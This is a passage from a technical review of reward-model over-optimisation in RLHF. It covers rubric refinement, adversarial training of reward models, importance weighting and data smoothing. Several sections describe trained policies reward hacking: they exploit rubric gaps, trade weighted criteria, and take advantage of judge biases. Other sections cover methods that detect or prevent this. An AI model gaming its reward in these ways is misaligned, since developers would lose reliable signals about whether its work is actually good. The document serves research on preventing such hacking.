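The evidence for diversity is weaker. Diversity raised the health win rate by 3 points, about 1.4 standard errors, and the finance win rate by less than 1 point, while accuracy on high-reward pairs fell slightly. All the win rates and benchmark scores improved, so diversity probably helps somewhat, but four pairs from a single strong model had already produced most of the improvement.

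Two simpler methods achieved health win rates similar to those of some of the refined rubrics. Fine-tuning the base policy to imitate Gemini's answers reached 25.8%, better than the prompt-only rubric and close to the one refined with a single great pair. The ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of pairs reached 30.7%, close to the rubric refined with four great pairs, but that rubric did clearly better on HealthBench, at 0.335 compared with 0.303.

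The researchers also continued training for much longer in health and finance. With the prompt-only rubric, or one refined with a single pair, the win rate and benchmark score peaked early, then fell quickly. With the rubrics refined on diverse great pairs, both measures stayed high for much longer, though over-optimisation still appeared late in training. This is the most direct evidence that exemplars reduce over-optimisation, because the policy and training method stayed the same while the rubric changed.

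### What the accuracy figures measure

Accuracy on high-reward pairs stayed below 50% for every rubric, but the paper counts ties as errors, so a coin toss is not a fair comparison. Suppose the prompt-only rubric tied on 30% of the pairs and ranked 57.6% of the rest correctly, which gives an accuracy of 40.3%. If refinement reduced the ties to 17% and the rubric still ranked 57.6% of the rest correctly, accuracy would rise to about 48%. The whole improvement could come from breaking ties, without the rubric becoming any more accurate on the pairs it does rank.

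A similar method provides some evidence for this. *RuACT* (2026) refines criteria that no longer separate a policy's responses by adding more specific ones. On 2,400 medical responses, this raised the share of pairs with different scores from 65.9% to 88.9%. Agreement with independent quality judgements, with half credit for ties, rose from 57.7% to 60.8%. If both measures cover the same pairs, the rubric agreed with those judgements on about 61.7% of the pairs it separated before refinement and 62.1% afterwards.

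Breaking ties is useful even if accuracy stays the same, because it gives GRPO more score differences to learn from. This depends on the criteria being relevant. When the new criteria were shuffled as a control, the share of pairs with different scores rose even further, to 90.4%, but agreement dropped to 53.6%.

The high-reward pairs in *Chasing the Tail* came from Qwen3-8B, and the low-reward pairs came from the weaker base policy. The high-reward pairs therefore measure accuracy on better responses, which are in the tail of true reward. They don't measure how often a bad response got one of the highest rubric scores.

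Another problem is that GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final responses. The researchers chose this setup so that disagreement between two models could not obscure the effect of the exemplars. But it means a policy can win more comparisons by matching GPT-4.1's particular preferences. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) found that language models often pick the same response as human experts without identifying the same reasons. Even the best of the 19 models tested recovered only around 40% of the experts' reasons, and GPT-4.1 was among the weaker ones. The benchmark scores are more reassuring, since experts wrote the criteria. These scores were 17% higher in health and 12% higher in finance with the diverse rubric than with the prompt-only one.

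### How policies exploit rubrics

A rubric can correctly rank the exemplars that shaped it and still overrate responses unlike them. Of the 12 criteria in the refined medical rubric, 11 reward something the response should include and only one penalises an error. A response could meet all 12 and add several false claims without losing points.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this kind of failure on a medical task, using strong models to check the criteria. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same group of leading models preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not have the rubric. Better checking could not fix this, because the rubric left out important ways a response can be bad.

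The weighted sum is another weakness. In the blood clot example, a response that fails to call the condition an emergency loses 3 points, but can make up for this by mentioning the imaging test (2 points) and the other nerves (1 point). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that policies learn to make such trades. They covered more criteria, but their answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured on criteria written by physicians. Grouping criteria that must all hold together raised appropriateness without reducing coverage. *Chasing the Tail* used the plain weighted average to isolate the effect of the rubrics, and acknowledges that it is not the best way to combine criteria.

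Policies can also exploit errors by the judge that checks the criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases to identify when a policy began to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check that doesn't require knowing the bias in advance. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. If the training judge's scores start to rise above the stronger judge's, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training judge's errors.

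### Searching for false high scores

Examples of excellent responses do little to expose these errors, because the errors occur on poor responses that nobody thought to include. Adversarial training searches for such responses and adds them to the training data as bad examples.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to do the searching. It works with two reward models, the target and a second one that acts as a check. Provided that the target's score is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt, the search policy earns

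target's score − λ × second model's score

and otherwise it earns much less. Both scores are in standard deviations, and the team tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 21. A response that scores 3 and 2 earns −17, although the target likes it better. The large λ steers the search away from good responses on which the models merely disagree about how good they are. Without the unequal weights, the search's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

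The team keeps only responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. It pairs each one with an ordinary response that has an above-average score and labels the ordinary response as better, without a human check. The team adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch. It then repeats the search against the new model. After two rounds, the search no longer finds successful attacks.

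The automatic labels rely on a link between disagreement and low quality. The team tested this link with a gold reward model and found that the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 among responses from the search policy, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses. Strong disagreement is thus a useful sign of a bad response, but mild disagreement is mostly noise, which is a reason to be careful with ensembles that penalise all disagreement during policy training.

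To test the method on widely used reward models, the team attacked three and asked annotators to judge 50 of the resulting pairs for each. The annotators agreed that the high-scoring response was worse in 100% of the pairs for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion, and 79% for one with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to responses with no punctuation.

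These figures also suggest how often the automatic labels might be wrong. In roughly a fifth of the pairs for the two Nemotron models, people did not find the high-scoring response worse, so marking it as worse would have been wrong or arbitrary. An unusual but excellent response could be wrongly marked as worse if the second reward model underrated it.

### The effect on over-optimisation

Bukharin and colleagues used adversarially trained reward models with 8 billion parameters to optimise a policy of the same size. In the experiment with a gold model, adversarial training raised the best gold score only slightly, but the score fell much less as policy training continued. In the experiment with human preference data, the policy stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinarily trained reward model, as judged by language models and a larger reward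 model on 128 prompts.

This is good evidence that adversarial training delays over-optimisation, though a simpler method did nearly as well as expected for the compute it uses. That method adds pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt, so it needs no search. Bukharin and colleagues call it a strong baseline but found training much more stable with their own method. Their full adversarial procedure takes 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

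Performance was best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and declined with more. The team suspects that the search finds many versions of the same few faults, so training on too many pairs causes overfitting. The search also can't find errors that the two reward models share, and the split-data experiment had the same limitation.

The search may find faults that an ordinary policy would rarely reach. When the team trained a policy for three times the best number of steps, its responses on test prompts met the strict definition of a successful attack only about 1% of the time. Most were decent but had quirks such as too much formatting. Training on the adversarial pairs still made ordinary policy training more stable, so some of what the reward model learned from them must have applied to ordinary policies' responses too.

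In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) corrupt existing responses instead of training a search policy. They swap words, change characters or insert unrelated sentences, then penalise the reward model if the corrupted version scores higher than the original. The labels are easy to trust because random damage rarely improves an answer.

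The tests gave an attacker up to 512 rounds of edits to make a rejected response outscore the preferred one. For a reward model with 3 billion parameters, combining several kinds of adversarial training reduced the success rate of simple character and word edits from 93% to 63%. But swaps that kept the text sounding natural still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. The attacker needed 83 steps on average, up from 49. Training against one kind of damage often gave little protection against another.

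The benefit for policies was modest. In comparisons scored by a language model judge, a Llama policy trained with the more robust reward model won about 46% and the policy trained with the ordinary one won 39% to 43%. The rest were ties. The policies trained with robust reward models also stayed closer to the starting model, so some of their advantage might come from milder optimisation. A comparison at equal KL divergence could have checked this.

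*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that avoids retraining the reward model. One model, the Hacker, searches for responses that the reward model overrates, and another, the Auditor, learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal representations. During policy training, the Auditor can then withhold rewards that look undeserved. However, the policy could learn to exploit the Auditor's errors as well as the reward model's.

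### Which kind of tail sample matters more

Training on exemplars improves the reward model's ranking of good responses, and training on adversarial samples removes false high scores. The earlier calculation for penalised training shows roughly how much each could help. At 4.5 nats of KL divergence, correcting a reversed order among the best 10% of responses raises the win rate by about 9 points. If the worst 1% of responses get the highest scores, the win rate is 8.8%. Finding nine-tenths of these responses and correcting their scores, so that only the worst 0.1% are still scored highest, would raise it to 78%.

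The gain would not last under stronger optimisation. At 5.9 nats, the remaining 0.1% would lower the win rate to 37%. Similarly, in the adversarial training experiments, over-optimisation came later but the best result barely improved.

Adversarial samples also tend to take less expertise to label than excellent answers from stronger models. Anyone can see that a response with gibberish in the middle is bad, while ranking two correct diagnoses takes medical knowledge. The harder part of adversarial training is finding the samples. A stronger model can write an excellent answer in one attempt, and the answer stays useful when the reward model changes. Bad responses that score high are specific to a reward model. The attacks that Bukharin and colleagues found transferred only weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the Nemotron models, so developers have to repeat the search after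 retraining.

No experiment has compared sampling from stronger models with adversarial search on the same policy and labelling budget, but some methods already combine them. Weaker examples can partly serve the same purpose as adversarial search. In *Chasing the Tail*, rubric refinements based on good responses were somewhat more likely to add penalties for mistakes than those based on great ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial search to repair faults in a rubric before policy training begins.

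The audit described earlier can help a developer decide where to start. If the tail excess is negative, the highest-scoring responses are worse than average, and adding more examples of excellent responses probably won't be enough. If the excess is clearly positive but many of the best responses tie, the developer will probably gain more by refining the criteria that separate them.

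## Weighting the tail samples already held

A developer who can't collect new responses can still change how much each existing one counts in training. The usual tool is the importance weight, a factor that makes a sample count more or less so that the data resemble another distribution. Here, that distribution is the optimised policy's responses, which come mostly from the upper tail.

### Importance weights and effective sample size

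For a single response, the weight is

w = P(response under the optimised policy) / P(response under the data's source)

Training multiplies the loss on that sample by w. If the optimised policy gives a response ten times as often as the base policy, the response counts ten times. With unlimited data, the weighted loss equals the loss on the optimised policy's own responses, as long as the source can produce all of them.

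With limited data, unequal weights make estimates noisier. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision:

(Σw)² / Σw²

For n equal weights this is n, and if one weight dwarfs the rest it is close to 1.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs come from the upper tail, and a developer gives each of them a weight of 100 and every other pair a weight of 1. The tail's share of the total weight rises from 1% to about 50%. The weights sum to 19,900 and their squares to 1,009,900, so the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to about 392. Anything learned from the whole dataset has a standard error about five times as large as before. Everything the reward model learns directly about the tail still comes from the same 100 pairs. One wrong label among them does as much harm as 100 wrong labels elsewhere.

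The same formula gives the loss in effective sample size from reweighting base-policy data to match best-of-N. A response at quantile u needs a weight of N·u^(N−1), and the average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1). For N = 16 this is 8.3, so the effective sample size for single responses is about 12% of the actual number. A preference pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights, so the share for pairs is the square of that, about 1.5%.

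| Distribution imitated | Share kept, single responses | Share kept, pairs | Effective pairs out of 44,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| best of 4 | 44% | 19% | 8,422 |
| best of 16 | 12% | 1.5% | 645 |
| best of 64 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 42 |

The dataset has only about four pairs with both responses in the top 1%, even though the effective size is 645. Rejection sampling with 16 draws would have supplied about 970.

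Reinforcement learning makes the problem much worse. The average squared weight is at least exp(KL), so at a KL of 10 nats the effective sample size is at most 1/22,000 of the actual sample size for single responses, and at most 1/485,000,000 for pairs. Exact weighting is therefore practical only when the policy has barely changed.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) apply importance weights to reward models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They observe that a reward model trained on base-policy responses is the best available fit for those responses, but may not be the best fit for the optimised policy's responses, even with unlimited data.

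The difference arises when the network can't represent the true reward exactly, so fitting some answers better means fitting others worse. With the earlier reward model that scores answers by length alone, extra weight on the longest labelled answers would make it reward length less, but only if labellers had judged some answers beyond the point where length stops helping. They had judged none, so no choice of weights would have helped.

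The method goes through the following steps:

1. Train a reward model on labelled pairs from the base policy, and optimise the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
2. Calculate how likely each response in the original pairs is under the new policy and under the base policy.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs and labels, weighting each pair by the product of its two ratios.
4. Continue optimising the policy, with the KL penalty now measured from the latest policy instead of the base policy.
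5. Repeat from step 2.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the weighted reward model's excess loss that grows in proportion to the largest weight. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model, three rounds with exact weights brought the policy close to the best possible reward, while ordinary training stalled.

In the language model experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled about 278,000 pairs and judged the final policies. The table gives win rates against reference responses for summaries of Reddit posts and for short chatbot requests.

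| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Weighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs (three), but the direction is the same in all six rows. Using GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge also gave a clear gain, from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method adds little training time, with three rounds taking 653 minutes compared with 549 for ordinary training.

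The weights probably caused little of this improvement, because they hardly move the training data toward the upper tail. To limit the noise, the team capped each ratio at about 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore about 10^0.001, or 1.002, and a pair that the new policy has made e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still gets a weight of 0.90.

The team's own ablation, with one run per setting, suggests that most of the gain came from another change, moving the reference point of the KL penalty. Ordinary training reached a win rate of 59.6%. Moving only the reference point, with the original reward model kept, raised it to 67.5%, and the full method with two rounds reached 68.6%. The change of reference point accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 3 points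 in the main experiment. A third round raised the win rate to 71.7%, but that gain has no matching control.

Stronger weights did not help either. Exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with no consistent trend, and all beat ordinary training. These results lack a comparison with a reward model retrained with equal weights. Two networks trained on the same data can make different mistakes, so replacing the reward model partway through could stop the policy from exploiting the old one's errors, whatever the weights are.

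Retraining the reward model more often made the results worse. This differs from the online experiments described earlier, where frequent retraining came with fresh labels. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that PPO's estimate of expected reward, which they reset in each round, needs time to become accurate again.

They also tested Weighted Preference Optimization, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. It weights each pair by its probability under the current policy, without dividing by its probability under the source. They report a consistent improvement over the unweighted method, but in their results the win rate rose in three of the six settings and fell in the other three.

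Calculating the ratio also requires knowing how likely the data's source was to produce each response. A developer who sampled all the pairs from one saved model can compute this probability, but that is usually impossible for a public dataset with responses from people and dozens of models.

### When networks ignore the weights

Weighting some training examples more heavily may have very little effect on a network that fits its training data perfectly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the classifiers assigned more images to the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 passes over the data, classifiers trained with very different class weights made similar predictions.

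The explanation also applies to the Bradley-Terry loss. When the preferred response has a large lead m, the gradient on a pair with weight w is about w·e^(−m) in size. An extra lead of ln(100), or 4.6 points, therefore cancels a weight of 100. If the network can rank every training pair correctly, it can keep widening all the leads, and 4.6 points becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of them. The boundary it learns then depends on which samples the data contain and hardly at all on their weights.

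Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The original experiments were on classification, but they included a language model, BERT, trained to recognise paraphrases. Under the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune it for three or four.

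Reward models also tend to train for only a few passes over the data, so weights can still have a large effect. Weights would probably have mattered less in the ten-pass training in *Chasing the Tail*. They can lose their effect even when labels are noisy, because a large network can memorise wrong labels too. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, the weights still had little effect.

Penalising large network parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the importance weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same contrast on the same image dataset. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the benefit of L2 regularisation also depends on settings unrelated to the importance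 weights. A developer can therefore choose the theoretically correct weights and not get the intended effect.

Removing samples was more reliable than weighting them. Discarding part of one class clearly changed the predictions of Byrd and Lipton's classifiers, even after long training. For a reward model, this would mean dropping ordinary pairs instead of giving tail pairs more weight. Copying tail pairs would not have the same effect, because copying a pair is another way of increasing its weight.

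### Strong preferences and rare ratings

Some preference datasets record how much better the preferred response is, and a developer can use this instead of probabilities. If the preferred response leads by Δ points, the ordinary loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. A margin loss changes it to

−log σ(Δ − m)

where m is larger for stronger preferences. At equal scores, a pair with m = 0 pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.5 and a pair with m = 2 with a force of 0.88. A related method multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference. If strengths of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, the effective sample size is still 86% of the original, so this is much gentler than importance weighting.

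Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 with a margin, which helped when the two responses clearly differed in quality, but a large margin lowered accuracy when they were similar. HelpSteer2-Preference compared a margin with scaling by strength and got better results from scaling.

Neither method targets the upper tail. Two excellent responses usually differ only slightly, so labellers record a weak preference between them and the loss gives the pair little weight. But if a polished answer with a dangerous error loses to a plain correct one, the preference should be strong, and the pair will get more weight. If the data include pairs like this, these losses are better suited to correcting false high scores than to ranking excellent responses.

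Methods for imbalanced regression give more weight to samples whose target values are rare. If 40% of responses have a quality rating of 4 and 1% have a rating of 5, inverse-frequency weights make each 5 count 40 times as much as each 4. Label distribution smoothing refines this by also counting nearby values, so a rating of 4.9 isn't treated as rare when 4.8 is common.

These methods need a rating for each response, which a preference pair doesn't provide. They also give extra weight to the very worst responses if those are rare, with rarity measured by the true rating rather than the proxy score. They are usually tested on tasks such as estimating a person's age from a photograph, and there is little sign that anyone has tried them on reward models.

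### Evidence against oversampling high scores

The main evidence against simply adding weight at the top comes from Pukdee and colleagues' study of best-of-N preference data. They argue that a response is useful partly because of where it lies between other responses. They define the "between mass" of two responses as the share of the base distribution whose true reward lies between theirs. If one response is at the 60th percentile and the other at the 90th, their between mass is 30%. The larger the between mass, the further apart best-of-N data push the two scores, which makes the order of the responses easier to learn.

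To test this, they changed the mix of responses before building the pairs. They ranked the responses to each prompt with a strong reward model, which served as the true reward, and picked a band covering 30% of them. To oversample the band, they kept every response inside it and only a fifth of those outside, which raised its share to about 68%. To thin it, they kept a fifth of the responses inside and all of those outside, which lowered its share to about 8%. They then drew four responses at a time, paired the best with a random one of the other three, and trained a reward model on 512 pairs.

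| Data | Changes that raised test accuracy | Changes that lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | oversampling low scores | oversampling high scores, thinning low scores |
| grade-school maths (GSM8K) | thinning the middle | oversampling high scores |
| general requests (UltraFeedback) | thinning the middle and upper range | oversampling the middle and upper range |

Oversampling the top band lowered accuracy on all three. On safety, the important comparisons are between harmful and acceptable responses, so more examples from the low end were useful. On mathematics, the generating model was already strong enough that its typical response scored about as high as the correct answers in the test set, while the incorrect answers scored much lower. Removing some responses from the middle band therefore left a larger share in the range that separated correct answers from incorrect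 ones.

However, the tests measured accuracy over all test pairs, few of which would compare two responses from the upper tail. In theory, oversampling the top 30% multiplies the between mass of any two responses within that band by 2.3, and that of any two responses below it by 0.45. The score gap between responses at the 90th and 99th percentiles would grow from 0.29 to 0.70 points under the earlier formula for best-of-N data, with N = 4. A reward model could therefore get better at ranking excellent responses while its overall accuracy fell.

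The formula depends on the ratio of the two percentiles, so between mass is also only a rough guide to these gaps. The 1st and 11th percentiles have the same between mass as the 89th and 99th, but with N = 4 the fitted gap is 7.2 points for the lower pair and 0.3 for the upper pair.

The mathematics test comes closest to checking for false high scores, because it pairs a correct answer with the incorrect answer that the strong reward model rated highest. But Pukdee and colleagues kept only pairs in which the correct answer scored at least two points higher. This removed the cases that matter most under strong optimisation, in which an incorrect answer scored higher than the correct one.

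The experiments were also small. The researchers trained only a final linear layer on a frozen language model, and they didn't optimise a policy against the resulting reward models. In Anthropic's controlled comparison, replacing ordinary pairs with pairs of higher-scoring responses did improve the policy. These findings are compatible because overall accuracy can fall while a policy's responses improve, as happened in one of the West-of-N experiments. Still, the 2026 results are a good reason to keep a broad range of responses in the data and to check accuracy separately in the tail and elsewhere.

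### Giving rare comparisons less influence

Iterative Data Smoothing, the training method that Zhu and colleagues propose, does the opposite of importance weighting. It reduces the influence of rarely compared responses, on the grounds that their labels mostly reflect chance.

The method treats each label as a number y, which starts at 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. In every round, it updates the reward model on the current labels, then moves each label toward the reward model's own prediction p:

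new y = (1 − β)·y + β·p

When two options often appear together, the reward model learns their observed win rate because their scores move much faster than the labels do. For options that rarely appear together, the label weakens before the scores have moved.

In the earlier three-option example, option 3 won its only comparison by luck, and the ordinary loss would have sent its score to infinity. Suppose all scores start at zero, the learning rate is 0.01 and β is 0.001, as in the paper's simulations. Option 1's score rises to about 0.4 because of its thousand comparisons with option 2. Option 3's score gains less than 0.01 before its label moves to the reward model's prediction, so the policy correctly chooses option 1.

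Stopping training early has a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues show that after a single update from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 would have about 461 net wins, and option 3 would have one. This helps explain why one pass over the data works well in practice. The rule is crude, though, because an option that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons would score higher than one that won 90 of 100, with 200 net wins against 80.

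They also tested the method on networks. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to relabel Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With the ordinary loss, test error began to rise after one or two passes, but with smoothing it kept falling. Policies trained against the ordinary reward models over-optimised within a few thousand steps, while the true reward kept rising for policies trained against the smoothed ones.

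These results are encouraging, but the theory doesn't fully explain them. It assumes that labels change slowly compared with the scores of often-compared options, and guarantees accurate scores for those options only if training stops before the labels have moved far. In the network experiments β was 0.7, so only 9% of the original label remained after two updates. Since nearly every pair in a language model's data occurs once, a pair can be "rarely compared" only in the sense that few others resemble it. The experiments didn't measure whether smoothing mainly affected such pairs, or whether any of them were in the upper tail.

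The main danger is that smoothing can overwrite a correct label that contradicts the reward model. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers and gives an overlong answer a 90% chance of winning, but the labeller rejected it. The answer's label starts at 0, and with β = 0.7, one update moves it to 0.63, which favours the wrong response. Such labels are the most valuable tail data because they show that the relation the reward model learned no longer holds.

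### Choosing between the two policies

The choice depends on whether the labels in the tail are more reliable than the reward model's extrapolation from ordinary responses. Suppose extrapolation typically misjudges some score gap in the tail by 0.5 points, and the tail labels alone estimate the same gap with a standard error of s. To minimise the expected squared error, the share of the final estimate that should come from the tail labels is

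0.5² / (0.5² + s²)

The 4.4 tail pairs in the 44,000-pair dataset give an s of about 0.95 and a share of 22%. The 971 pairs from best-of-16 sampling give an s of 0.064 and a share of 98%. The two sources should get equal weight at about 16 pairs, if all the pairs bear on the same distinction.

Giving tail pairs more weight is reasonable when there are many of them, careful judges labelled them, and the reward model still misranks them because ordinary pairs dominate its training. Giving them less weight makes more sense when there are only a handful, no more are coming, and their labels are noisy. A developer can try several weights, including equal ones, and compare the resulting reward models on tail pairs kept out of training.

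The two weighting policies also fail in different ways. Too much weight on a few labels that are favourable by chance can create a false high score, and optimisation will then push the model towards it. Too little weight leaves an excellent kind of answer underrated, so the model misses an improvement but doesn't get worse. When there are few tail pairs and optimisation will be strong, too little weight is usually less harmful.
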